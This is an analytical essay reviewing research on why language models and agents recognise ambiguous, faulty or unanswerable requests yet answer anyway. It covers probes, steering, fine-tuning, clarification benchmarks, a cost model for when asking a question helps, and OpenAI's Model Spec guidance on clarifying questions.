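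Ahn and colleagues then read 646 pairs of GPT-4 replies. In each pair, GPT-4 had called a question problematic when judging it but answered it without objection. In about 35% of the pairs, it did the arithmetic and ignored basic facts about the world. In one question, Jake holds 561 club cards from a collection that contained 543, and returns 111. GPT-4 answered 93, which is 543 − 561 + 111. In about 25%, it answered a part that made sense and ignored the rest. For instance, it explained enthalpy in metalworking without correcting the claim that quenching and tempering are the same. In about 12%, it gave a helpful-looking answer to a question it had called incoherent. More than a quarter of the pairs fit none of these patterns.

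Only the third pattern looks like an effect of training models to be helpful, and even that explanation is a guess based on the reply. The example is also weak evidence of recognition. The question uses "synclines" for the folded rock layers where geologists look for oil, but these are usually anticlines, which arch upwards. When judging the question, GPT-4 said that it was ungrammatical and mixed two concepts, but didn't mention anticlines. It had noticed a problem but hadn't identified the error, so it had no correction to leave out of its answer.

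### Training a model to choose between checking and answering

If models can already diagnose faulty questions, they should be able to learn to do so unprompted from their own diagnoses. Ahn and colleagues tested this with self-distillation, or training a model on its own outputs. They collected an ordinary answer and a diagnosis from Qwen2.5-72B for each of 14,408 training questions. They then added a marker to the start of each output to identify it as an answer or a diagnosis, and fine-tuned Qwen on both. The trained model writes a marker first, so it chooses between diagnosing and answering before it writes anything else.

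With no hint, the Qwen model trained on its own outputs handled 67.8% of the faulty test questions correctly, up from 10.8%. A version trained on GPT's outputs reached only 42.7%. No stronger model had to supply the diagnoses. The result shows that Qwen's tendency to answer was easy to change, and that it could already write the objections it had been leaving out.

Qwen may not have learned when to object. Every training question came with both a diagnosis, weighted 1, and an answer, weighted 0.6. The examples therefore don't distinguish sound questions from faulty ones, and the loss on the marker is lowest when the model chooses to diagnose with a probability of 1/1.6, or 62.5%, for every question.

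The version trained on GPT's outputs separated faulty questions from sound ones to some extent. It chose the diagnosis marker for 54% of the faulty questions, 32% of a set of causal-reasoning questions and 20% of GPQA, a set of hard science questions. But those two benchmarks differ from the students' questions in style as well as soundness. Corrected versions of the faulty questions would have been a fairer comparison.

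Ahn and colleagues don't give these rates for the self-distilled model, which improved most, but they report that its accuracy on the two benchmarks hardly changed. Its accuracy was low to begin with, at about 34% on GPQA's four-option questions, so some unnecessary objections could have replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway.

Among the remaining errors, Ahn and colleagues list a model's answer to an underspecified question about how many swimming pools a giraffe's drinking water would fill over ten years. The question didn't give the size of a pool, so the model assumed 200,000 liters, stated that assumption, and calculated about 0.91 pools. But this is a perfectly good reply for a user who wanted a rough comparison.

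### Impossible sums and the refusal direction

Du and Hu looked for recognition in the model's hidden states before it had written anything. Their questions break formal rules. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, and asking Python whether the number 1 starts with the character "1" raises an error because numbers have no such operation. Some models still answered 0 to the first question and True to the second.

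The researchers paired possible math and code prompts with impossible ones and ran them through 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed the 100 dimensions along which the possible prompts varied most, then subtracted the average hidden state for possible prompts from the average for impossible ones. The resulting direction separated new prompts of the two kinds with a mean AUROC of 0.939. Unlike the "ambiguity neurons", the method also passed a check for reliance on prompt length, scoring 0.799 on a separate set of math word problems where length was no help.

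Du and Hu then compared this direction with one that earlier work had linked to safety refusals, which they built from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The two were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.087, or about 85 degrees. They conclude that the models detect impossibility but that the pathway for refusing harmful requests doesn't respond to it.

That rules out only one way recognition could affect the reply, and not an especially likely one. Almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and a question about an undefined cotangent has little in common with a request for a bomb recipe. The comparison matters even less for ambiguity, because a clarifying question isn't a refusal.

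In a second, more relevant comparison, Du and Hu built another direction from impossible prompts alone, by contrasting those where the model pointed out the problem with those where it answered anyway. The cosine between this direction and the recognition direction averaged 0.40 over six combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that recognizing a problem is partly connected to pointing it out, as it should be.

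The steering results suggest the same thing. Adding the recognition direction made models treat possible prompts as invalid, and subtracting it made them answer impossible prompts that they had previously objected to. In Mistral 7B, both effects were 33 to 44 points larger than those from a random direction, for math and for code. Results for the other three models were less consistent, and Qwen3-14B's effect on math stayed below 30 points whether the direction was added or subtracted. Still, if strengthening the signal produces objections, the signal must be able to affect the reply, so "routing failure" seems too strong a term. In the cases that go wrong, the signal may be too weak to outweigh the tendency to answer. This would be the internal counterpart of the high threshold for asking that GPT-4o showed on AmbigQA.

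Du and Hu also compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned counterparts. The cosine with the refusal direction changed by −0.008 to +0.110, and recognition was already strong in the pretrained models (mean AUROC of about 0.98 on math), so instruction tuning evidently didn't create the separation.

The result counts against the idea that later training cut an existing link between recognition and refusal, but it doesn't rule out later training as a cause. The link may have been missing after pretraining, and later training, which could have added it, may never have done so. The comparison also covers only the refusal direction, because the researchers couldn't build the more relevant direction for pretrained models, which don't follow instructions reliably enough.

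### Reasoning models that run out of room

Models that reason at length before replying have more opportunity to notice a problem and act on it. Liu and colleagues tested five such models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on math problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact or making it ambiguous. Their prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

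The table shows what happened on 284 unanswerable problems. The last two columns describe an intervention that Liu and colleagues designed, explained below.

| Model | Declined (%) | Made up an answer (%) | Never finished (%) | Declined with intervention (%) | Accuracy on answerable problems, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 27.8 | 55.3 | 60.9 | 62.0 → 60.9 |
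| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 25.0 | 53.9 | 73.9 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 25.0 | 38.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 → 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 16.6 | 36.3 | 75.3 | 60.9 → 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 17.9 | 27.8 | 78.2 | 66.6 → 65.0 |

Despite the paper's title, the most common failure in every model was giving no answer. The models kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, often returning to the same doubt. In the paper's example, a problem uses an operation symbol without defining it. The model writes that information may be missing, considers whether the operation has some standard property, and starts again. It recognizes the gap but never decides how to respond, and it is hardly hiding its doubts to please the user.

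Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had noticed the flaw by interrupting their reasoning at several points and asking for a final answer. In more than half of the unfinished cases, the model could say "I don't know" when interrupted. They also asked it to explain why the question was unanswerable, and many explanations were correct. But that prompt states that the question is unanswerable, so it tests whether a model can find a flaw it has been told exists.

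The probes are better evidence because they also had to classify answerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most were right more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, so they may partly have picked up doubts that the model had already written down. But if a written doubt doesn't change the final reply, the model has still recognized a problem without acting on it.

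When the probe rated a problem as probably unanswerable, Liu and colleagues inserted an instruction that warned the model of missing information, told it to stop and say "I don't know" if its reasoning depended on that information, and prompted it to finish early. The models declined far more often and lost at most about 2.5 points of accuracy on answerable problems. Ending the reasoning early without the warning helped less and increased made-up answers. Liu and colleagues didn't try giving the same warning on every problem. In Kamiński and colleagues' experiments, a one-line instruction to abstain did better than a probe, so the warning may have helped more than the probe did.

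### A verdict before the action

Aggarwal tested whether models act on a judgment they first have to make themselves. In the main test, Aggarwal asked 12 models whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. They gave a forecast in 6.5% of cases when shown only the question, and in 54.0% when also shown a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

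Telling the models to classify the question's predictability before acting cut the second figure to 10.2%. When they saw the panel, the models called the outcome irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time. Across the runs with and without a panel, they gave that verdict in 910 cases and went on to make a forecast in only 4 of them. Nearly all the forecasts they still made under this instruction came from the other cases.

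Two controls make this stronger evidence than a high hit rate alone. A placebo instruction of similar length, telling the models to be thorough and diligent, reduced forecasts only to 47.6%, so extra instructions alone don't explain the drop. Asking for the verdict also had no measurable negative effect on questions the panel could answer, where a general tendency to decline would have shown up.

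The result could mean that the models judged the question unpredictable all along but ignored that judgment, or that they made the judgment only because they were instructed to. In the second case, there was no recognition to ignore. Once a model writes "this cannot be predicted", it conditions on those words like any other text, and a forecast would be an odd continuation.

Averages also hide large differences between models. In a related test with market panels, four models never made a forecast, and three made one nearly every time with or without a full panel. Three Claude models made forecasts 1.4% of the time without a full panel and 40.3% of the time with one. Panels filled with invented numbers had as much effect as real ones. We would have less reason to expect such different behavior if models in general failed to use what they recognize. Differences in how companies train their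 models are an obvious possible explanation, though the experiment doesn't test it.

Training can replace the instruction. Aggarwal fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 synthetic cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Unlike Ahn and colleagues' training data, these included matched cases where the evidence did settle the question, so the model had to learn to tell the two kinds apart. After training, the model made no forecasts on the original 40 market cases. It also declined questions about a die that had already been rolled and covered, but answered most questions about whether an alarm would ring before the hour, so it wasn't just declining anything about the future.

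The trained models depended on having room to reason. When the prompt left no space for reasoning, they reasoned in none of 288 replies. They often searched the web for an event that hadn't happened yet instead of declining, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell from at least 89% to between 46% and 78%. If a model has to write out a judgment before it can act on it, its failure without that writing is closer to a missing step than to knowledge it had but didn't show.

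*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a simpler task, in which gpt-oss-20b moved through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The researchers estimated what the model's hidden states encoded about its situation, inferred from its choices which positions it preferred, and measured how much value its moves lost compared with the best move given that information. The loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the information became harder to read from the hidden states. When the researchers inserted reasoning text from another decision, the model's move followed that text, whereas the edits they tried on its hidden states had limited effect.

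The numbers are rough, because the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. But the transplants suggest that text in front of the model affects its next action more than information that is only in its hidden states, which would explain why a written verdict works so well.

### From impossible questions to ambiguous ones

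A model can detect an impossible question, such as one that asks for an undefined cotangent, by applying a rule to the question itself. An ambiguous question like "Who played Annie?" breaks no rule, and any one of the actresses is a true answer under some reading, so a model that checked every question for errors could still miss the ambiguity. Du and Hu limit their claims by type of question. Their steering worked less well on questions whose answer was missing from a passage, where adding the recognition direction shifted replies by at most 24 points.

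Huang and colleagues suggest that ambiguity should be the easier case, because "the competing readings are present in the request", whereas nothing in a request shows that a fact is missing. This is true of a pronoun with two possible referents, but a model can find the competing readings of the Annie question only by using what it knows about films. The evidence from flawed questions should therefore apply best to ambiguities that a model can find in the text it is given.

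*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes 82 examples, out of 654, in which an instruction refers to one object but the picture shows several that fit, such as "the computer" when there is more than one on the desk. OpenAI's o3 dealt with the ambiguity in 37.8% of these cases when simply given the instruction. When asked whether there were several possible referents, it answered yes in 97.6%. GPT-4o's figures were 37.0% and 95.1%.

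This is the same gap, for real ambiguity, and the test has the same flaw as FaultyScience, because every picture in the group was ambiguous and "yes" was always right. A general habit of saying yes can't explain o3's score, since o3 correctly said no 96.5% of the time when asked whether a missing object was present. But it could still have said that nearly any picture had several possible referents.

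Yan and colleagues also had the models write their reasoning before their answer, and scored the two separately. Only pages with contradictory facts, such as a product listing with two different brands, produced a large gap between the scores in both o3 and GPT-4o. On these pages, o3's reasoning scored 35 points higher than its answers, and GPT-4o's scored 38 points higher. For ambiguous references, the differences were 1 and 12 points, or about one and ten examples. The models often noticed a contradiction but left it out of the answer. They seldom did this with an ambiguity, which suggests that in most failures their reasoning never mentioned a second possible object.

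Agents' behavior is harder to interpret. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that received instructions with an ambiguous verb, happened to choose the less risky reading, and never mentioned the other. It calls this "safety-by-luck" and concludes that the model hadn't recognized the ambiguity. That doesn't follow from the agents' silence, because a model that saw both readings and chose the safer one without saying so would look the same. Reasoning traces would help tell these cases apart. Wen and colleagues took them into account when classifying how research agents handled underspecified questions, and for every agent the most common result was still no sign that it had noticed the underspecification.

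A model can detect a problem and still give a reply that ignores it, and this probably happens with some ambiguous requests. But the evidence that this is common comes from cases involving contradictions and broken rules. When an ambiguity depends on background knowledge, a simpler possible explanation is that the model never considers the second reading unless someone asks about it.

### Unused or untrained

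If a finished model fails to use its recognition that a request is ambiguous, the reason might be that training never taught it to. Showing that the recognition goes unused is therefore no argument against an explanation based on training.

But two explanations based on training are easily confused. The first is that rewards for answering suppressed a model's habit of asking. The second is that the model never had the habit and training didn't create it. The argument from incentives depends on the first, since its fourth premise is that training reduced asking. Du and Hu's comparison of pretrained and tuned models fits the second better, at least for impossible questions. Ahn and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that writing one token at a time makes it hard for any model to check a request first. If so, even rewarding models for asking would do little without a separate decision step.

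An experiment could separate these explanations by training several copies of one pretrained model differently. It would need matched pairs of ambiguous and clear requests, such as the questions about Annie and Neo. The ambiguous requests would also have to be distinguishable from the clear ones in the pretrained model's hidden states while it is only answering. Otherwise, the model would have no recognition to use.

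The first copy would learn from dialogues in which the assistant answers every request, including ambiguous ones. The second would learn from the same number of dialogues, but with only clear requests, so it would not be trained to answer ambiguous ones. The third would get the second copy's dialogues plus a few hundred examples from an unrelated subject, such as cooking, in which the assistant asks about ambiguous requests and answers matching clear ones. The fourth would get the same training as the third, but with a short verdict before each reply in the added examples. All four would then get the film questions, with no mention of ambiguity.

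If rewards suppress asking, the second copy should ask about Annie more often than the first. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model trained only on answers may pick up a general habit of answering. If the model never had a habit of asking, the first two copies should rarely ask, while the third should ask about Annie but not about Neo, even though it had no training on films. If only the fourth asks about Annie but not about Neo, models need the separate step. If the third and fourth ask about Neo as often as about Annie, they have learned to ask questions but not to tell which requests need them.

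## Whether asking is the right response to recognized ambiguity

A model that recognizes an ambiguity and answers anyway has failed the user only if another reply would have been better. The argument from incentives assumes this in its third premise, that asking would have served the user better than answering. But the user has to read a clarifying question, reply and wait, and may have meant the obvious reading all along.

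### When a question is worth its cost

A model should ask when the expected gain from knowing what the user means is greater than the cost of the question. Suppose a request has two readings, which users mean 70% and 30% of the time, and the model can answer both correctly. Let a correct answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model simply answers the likelier reading, the expected value is 0.7. If it asks first, it always ends up with the correct answer, so the value is 1 − c, where c is the cost of the question on the same scale. Asking is better if 1 − c is more than 0.7, which means that c has to be less than 0.3. With a split of 95% to 5%, c has to be less than 0.05. In general, if the likeliest reading has probability p, asking beats guessing when

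c < 1 − p

Instead of asking, the model can answer each reading. This is worth 1 − d, where d is the value lost because the user has to find the right answer in a longer reply. It beats asking whenever d is less than c, the value lost by asking, however likely each reading is. For "Who played Annie?", a second and third name add only one line, so d is tiny.

The model can also answer the likelier reading and state its assumption. The user then has to write back only if the assumption is wrong. If writing back costs r, the value is

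p + (1 − p)(1 − r) = 1 − (1 − p)r

The table compares the four replies using made-up but reasonable penalties: 0.10 if the user has to answer a question, 0.04 if they have to read a longer reply and 0.20 if they have to correct a wrong assumption.

| Reply | Value with a 70/30 split | Value with a 95/5 split |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the likelier reading silently | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Ask | 0.90 | 0.90 |
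| Answer both readings | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Answer and state the assumption | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Asking is much better than a silent guess in the first column and worse in the second, but it isn't the best reply in either. If correcting an assumption takes no more effort than answering a question, stating the assumption is always better than asking, because only some users have to write back. Asking is better only if a correction takes more than three times as much effort as answering the question with the 70/30 split, or more than 20 times as much with the 95/5 split.

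A wrong guess can be hard to correct. An agent may spend an hour on the wrong task before the user sees the assumption, or the user may overlook it in a long report and rely on the wrong answer. Some actions can't be undone. Microsoft's design guideline *Scope services when in doubt* gives the example of an assistant that places phone calls and isn't sure whether the user means Bill G. or Bill C. Suppose the likelier reading has probability p, calling the right person is worth 1, and asking first subtracts c. If calling the wrong person is worth −H instead of 0, asking beats guessing when c is less than (1 − p)(1 + H). With H at 9 and a 95/5 split, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.5, so even an annoying question about an unlikely reading can be worthwhile.

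Poor recognition makes asking less useful. In Su and Cardie's study, about 64% of the AmbigQA questions that GPT-4o flagged as ambiguous actually were. If all of those had a 70/30 split, and asking about the clear ones gained nothing, asking about a flagged question would gain 0.64 × 0.3, or about 0.19, on average. With a 95/5 split, it would gain only 0.03. Missing knowledge also makes asking less useful. A model that has learned only about the 2016 *Jungle Book* can ask which film the user means, but it can't say who voiced the snake in the 1967 one.

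### Estimating when a question will help

To apply the rule, a model must roughly estimate how likely each reading is. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) split the problem into three tasks: deciding when to ask, deciding what to ask, and using the user's reply. They tested GPT-3 and four Llama 2 models on AmbigQA, on pairs of ambiguous sentences where the model had to judge whether the first implies the second, and on English sentences whose French translation depends on missing context.

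They concentrated on the first and third tasks. For the second, they showed GPT-3.5 all the readings and had it write the clarifying questions and the reply a user would give for each reading. The models therefore probably got better questions than they could have written themselves.

To estimate how often people mean each reading of an AmbigQA question, Zhang and Choi treated the answers that annotators had originally given in Natural Questions, before anyone searched for other readings, as samples of what users want. The annotators hadn't typed the queries, so this is only an approximation, but it is more realistic than treating every reading as equally likely.

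The measured benefit of clarification depends heavily on how the readings are weighted. When every reading counted equally, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 22.7% to 40.8%, a gain of 18 points. With the more realistic weights, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8%, a gain of 10 points. The gain was smaller because GPT-3 had usually guessed the common reading already, so asking often didn't help. Benchmarks that weight every annotated reading equally will therefore exaggerate the value of asking.

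With the realistic weights, the Llama models gained between 10.6 and 14.6 points. By the decision rule, asking about every ambiguous question is better than guessing silently for these models only if the burden of asking a question is less than roughly 10% to 15% of the value of a correct answer. GPT-3 still got over a third of the questions wrong after clarification, so a model with more knowledge could gain more from each reply.

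A model can do better by choosing which questions to ask. Zhang and Choi designed a method for this, called INTENT-SIM, which works in four steps:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The share of replies in each group serves as an estimate of how likely users are to mean it. The entropy of these shares, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, is the score, and requests with high scores get a question first.

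For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model's clarifying question was whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Eight of the ten simulated replies meant wins and two meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. The entropy would have been zero if all ten had meant the same thing. For "There, on the trunk", the replies split 60/40 between the back of a car and a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits.

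An earlier method, semantic entropy, groups the model's answers to the request, while INTENT-SIM groups simulated replies from the user. Semantic entropy can confuse ambiguity in the request with ignorance in the model, because a model also gives varied answers when it is making them up. INTENT-SIM should avoid this, since a user's reply about which trunk they mean doesn't depend on whether the model can translate the word.

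Zhang and Choi then let each system ask about a fixed share of the requests. A system that picks 10% at random should get about 10% of the gain from asking about every request. With the same share, INTENT-SIM got between 6% and 24% across six combinations of model and task, and 14% on average. Zhang and Choi write in their summary that the method doubles the gain from random selection, but it did so in only one of the six combinations. On AmbigQA with GPT-3, it performed exactly as well as semantic entropy at every share tested. Its AUROC for identifying requests where clarification would help ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, but it was the highest of the four methods in four of the six combinations.

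These are old models, and newer ones may be much better at predicting when a question will help. But a model that can hardly predict this should rarely ask unless asking has almost no downside, whatever its training rewarded. The score also measures only how divided users are likely to be. It doesn't account for how much harm a wrong guess would do or whether the model could use the reply.

### Stated assumptions in research reports

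A wrong guess by a deep research agent can waste a lot of the user's time, because the user may read a long report before noticing that it is about something else. Wen and colleagues studied what such agents do when a question lacks important details. To find out which details people leave out, they compared the first and final versions of 203 questions that three junior researchers had put to an agent over two weeks. In 176 of them, the final version added something, usually the scope (such as a period or a group of patients), a technical term, or a preference about the answer.

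They then removed the same kinds of detail from three sets of research questions. GPT-5.4 mini labeled each run "Ask" (a question instead of an answer), "Assume" (an answer under a stated assumption) or "Unaware" (no sign of noticing the gap). In a sample of 192 runs, its labels closely matched human labels. The table shows the results with all three kinds of detail removed. The scores measure how well the answers met the needs expressed in the original question.

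| Agent | Questions | Ask (%) | Assume (%) | Unaware (%) | Score, complete → incomplete question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 | 0.791 → 0.294 |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 | 0.477 → 0.308 |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 0.457 → 0.258 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 | 0.610 → 0.215 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 | 0.524 → 0.377 |
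| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 | 0.391 → 0.214 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 | 0.840 → 0.334 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 | 0.438 → 0.207 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 | 0.431 → 0.259 |

"Unaware" was the most common category in every case except DR Tulu on DeepResearch Bench. When agents noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption, though on ResearchQA GPT-5.4 asked more often than it assumed. Scores fell by 26% to 65% when details were missing.

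The "Assume" runs usually lost more quality than the "Unaware" ones. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because agents notice the more serious gaps. If so, the comparison doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half the questions have a mild gap, which lowers the score by 10 points, and half have a severe one, which lowers it by 40. The agent notices 10% of the mild gaps and 50% of the severe ones. It states an assumption whenever it notices a gap, but this doesn't change its score. For every 100 questions of each kind, it states an assumption on 10 mild and 50 severe ones and loses an average of 35 points on them. It loses an average of about 21 points on the rest, so stating assumptions looks harmful even though it has no effect.

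A fair test would use the same question twice, decide at random whether the agent has to state its assumption, and include a user who can respond. The scores compared each report with the original question, so an agent got no credit for warning the user that it might have answered the wrong one. For example, when "a fungus" replaced the species name *Duddingtonia flagrans* in a question about fungi that trap worms, DR Tulu said it took the question to be about two kinds of fungal structure. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A real user could have seen the mistake at once and named the species. When agents asked questions, nobody answered them. The study therefore shows that missing details harm research reports, but not whether asking or stating an assumption would have helped more.

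### How stated assumptions change the gap

The gap between recognizing ambiguity and acting on it depends on whether stating an assumption counts as acting. In 52% of its runs on DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu acknowledged that something was missing. It failed to act in 98% of those runs if only asking counts, but in none of them if stating an assumption counts too. For GPT-5.4 on ResearchQA, counting stated assumptions reduces the failures from 30% to zero.

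Wen and colleagues counted an agent as recognizing a gap only if it showed this in its reasoning or its answer, so an agent that detected the gap but never mentioned it would count as unaware. Their categories therefore can't measure the hidden recognition that Su and Cardie have in mind, but they show how much visible recognition an ask rate leaves out.

By the labels in Su and Cardie's study, at most 19% of any model's replies could contain a caveat or a stated assumption, so counting those replies would leave most of GPT-4o's gap on AmbigQA in place. But if GPT-4o's replies were like those Baan and colleagues labeled by hand, most of the gap would disappear.

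Counting every stated assumption as recognition is too generous, however, because agents may state assumptions out of habit. DR Tulu stated them in 38% of runs on DeepResearch Bench when only the user's preferences were missing, even though losing those preferences lowered its score by just 0.016. As with verdicts, researchers could correct for this by subtracting the rate at which a model states assumptions on clear requests from its rate on ambiguous ones. Wen and colleagues report the categories only for incomplete questions, so their data don't allow this.

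### Missing details in long tasks

In a long task, an agent can't show the user a quick answer and wait for a correction. *LHAW* measures how much worse agents perform when a detail is missing and how much they recover by asking. Its 285 incomplete tasks were made by deleting one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of real programming problems. In half of the test runs, the agents could send questions to a language model that played the user. The simulated user supplied the deleted details if asked about them, and otherwise told the agent to use its judgment.

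The table shows the share of tasks that two models from late 2025 completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark | Model | Complete task (%) | Detail missing (%) | Detail missing, could ask (%) | Runs with a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 61.5 | 33.8 | 40.3 | 87 |
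| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |

The gains on MCP-Atlas are far larger than those on AmbigQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both completed 32 percentage points more tasks when they could ask questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than half as many. The gain per question thus depends a lot on which questions a model asks.

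The benchmark's construction exaggerates the losses. For MCP-Atlas, the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.2 and two other models had completed at least once in three attempts, so GPT-5.2's 100% was guaranteed. They then chose the incomplete versions so that no agent had succeeded on half of them in trial runs. Users' own omissions will often matter less. In 20 of the 100 incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks, the agents in the trial runs could reliably infer what was missing.

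On SWE-Bench Pro, not asking was partly justified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs, yet without help it completed more of the tasks with missing details than GPT-5.2 did (79% against 69%). Programming agents can often work out a missing detail from the existing code. But GPT-5.2 reached 91% with the user's help, which suggests Sonnet could have solved some of the remaining tasks if it had asked. On TheAgentCompany, by contrast, both models asked in most runs and gained only about six points.

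### Telling an agent that questions are expensive

*LHAW* also tests whether an agent asks less when the user's time is valuable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks three times each with different notes about the user added to its instructions. When it couldn't ask, it passed an average of 39.3% of a task's checkpoints.

| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking (points) |
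|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| In a live session, waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

With the very busy user, the agent asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points per run. Over 300 runs, that gain equals the checkpoints of about 50 full tasks, or about 0.40 of a task per question. Without a note, the agent asked 62 more questions, and each added about 0.32 of a task. With the waiting user, it asked a further 80, and each added only about 0.09. Under the decision rule, an agent should ask those last 80 questions only if each one burdens the user by less than about a tenth of the finished task's value.

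The agent did ask fewer questions when told the user was busy, and the extra questions it asked a waiting user were mostly of little use. But it wasn't very selective when it cut back. Compared with no note, the warning that the user was very busy reduced the number of questions by 33% and the gain from them by 28%. Dropping the least useful third would have reduced the gain much less. Zhang and Choi found a more severe form of this weakness in older models. The result also fits the experiments that used a probe to decide when a model should ask, in which better timing did not reliably improve results.

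Without further training, the persona notes change how often a model asks. A model's ask rate under one prompt therefore reflects what the prompt implies about the user as well as whether the model has recognized the ambiguity. Su and Cardie's answering prompt gave no indication that anyone was waiting for a question.

### What people do

If asking were the natural reaction to any recognized ambiguity, people should do it too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 written conversations between pairs of people playing a building game in Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure and gave instructions to the other, the builder, who placed the blocks. Experts had marked the expressions that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end" when a row of red blocks has two ends.

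The builders hardly ever asked about these expressions. The conversations contained 40 ambiguous references and 182 clarification questions, but Madge and colleagues found only one case where a question came near an ambiguous reference. Many of the references didn't need resolving. If the architect writes "that's perfect", it makes no difference whether "that" is the last block or the whole tower. In other cases the builder guessed, placed the blocks and asked "like this?", which is close to stating an assumption and letting the user correct it.

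Guessing sometimes failed. One architect asked for blocks on each side of "the previous one", and the builder chose the wrong block. The architect replied that they didn't mean the block just placed, and the builder moved the blocks. In this game a correction takes a few seconds, so the decision rule favors guessing.

The same players often asked about the task itself. When an architect wanted two blocks added on either side of a yellow one to make a T, the builder asked what color they should be. The game has six colors, so if all are equally likely, a guess is right only one time in six, and asking is better than guessing even if it uses up most of the benefit of a correct move. Builders also asked which way a row should point. People seem to ask only when they have no good guess.

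Madge and colleagues gave the same conversations to several language models in the builder's role. In 16 places, an expression could refer to more than one object in the game, and the human builders had asked about none of them. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five, and no other model did so for more than three. But the models were told that they "MUST include a question" if an instruction was potentially unclear, so these results are weak evidence of how often they would ask by default.

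The results from Madge and colleagues also don't establish that people ask the right amount, because the study did not test whether more questions would have helped the builders. The players were equals in a game where mistakes had no consequences, while someone who asks an assistant to book a flight may want it to check more often. But the results do undermine the assumption that people who don't ask are either unaware of the ambiguity or afraid of displeasing the other person. For example, a builder who doesn't ask which end is meant by "the red end" may have seen both ends and picked one.

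The weak point in all these comparisons is still the value of c for real users. Zhang and Choi limit the number of questions because, they note, the right number depends on the field and the user's preferences. *LHAW* lists three drawbacks of asking (the interruption, the delay and the loss of trust if there are too many questions), but measures only the benefits. A simulated user never gets annoyed, so its answers can't show when a person would have preferred a guess.

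### What developers want their models to do

Developers have to decide when a model should ask without knowing c exactly. OpenAI, for example, has published a detailed guideline on this in its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version uses essentially the decision rule above. The model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and look for the missing information in the context or in other sources before asking the user.

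By default, the model should usually "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what information would improve the answer, unless the task is too unclear or the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. Under a more binding part of the document, the model should assume that users have ordinary goals and avoid trivial questions. The advice is more cautious for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a text message that could go to a user's ex instead of their spouse.

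Four examples show where OpenAI draws the line:

- A user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The model should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant another Rochester. Asking "New York or Minnesota?" breaks the guideline.
- A user asks who is on the roster of the Giants. The model should ask whether they mean the baseball team in San Francisco, the football team in New York or the baseball team in Tokyo, unless it already knows which team they follow. Guessing without any context breaks the guideline.
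- A user wants help with a Valentine's Day card for their husband. The model should ask about the tone and about shared memories, because a generic card would be of little use.
- A developer wants some code translated into JavaScript and nothing else in the reply. The model should choose a likely environment for the code and note its choice in a comment. Asking breaks the guideline.

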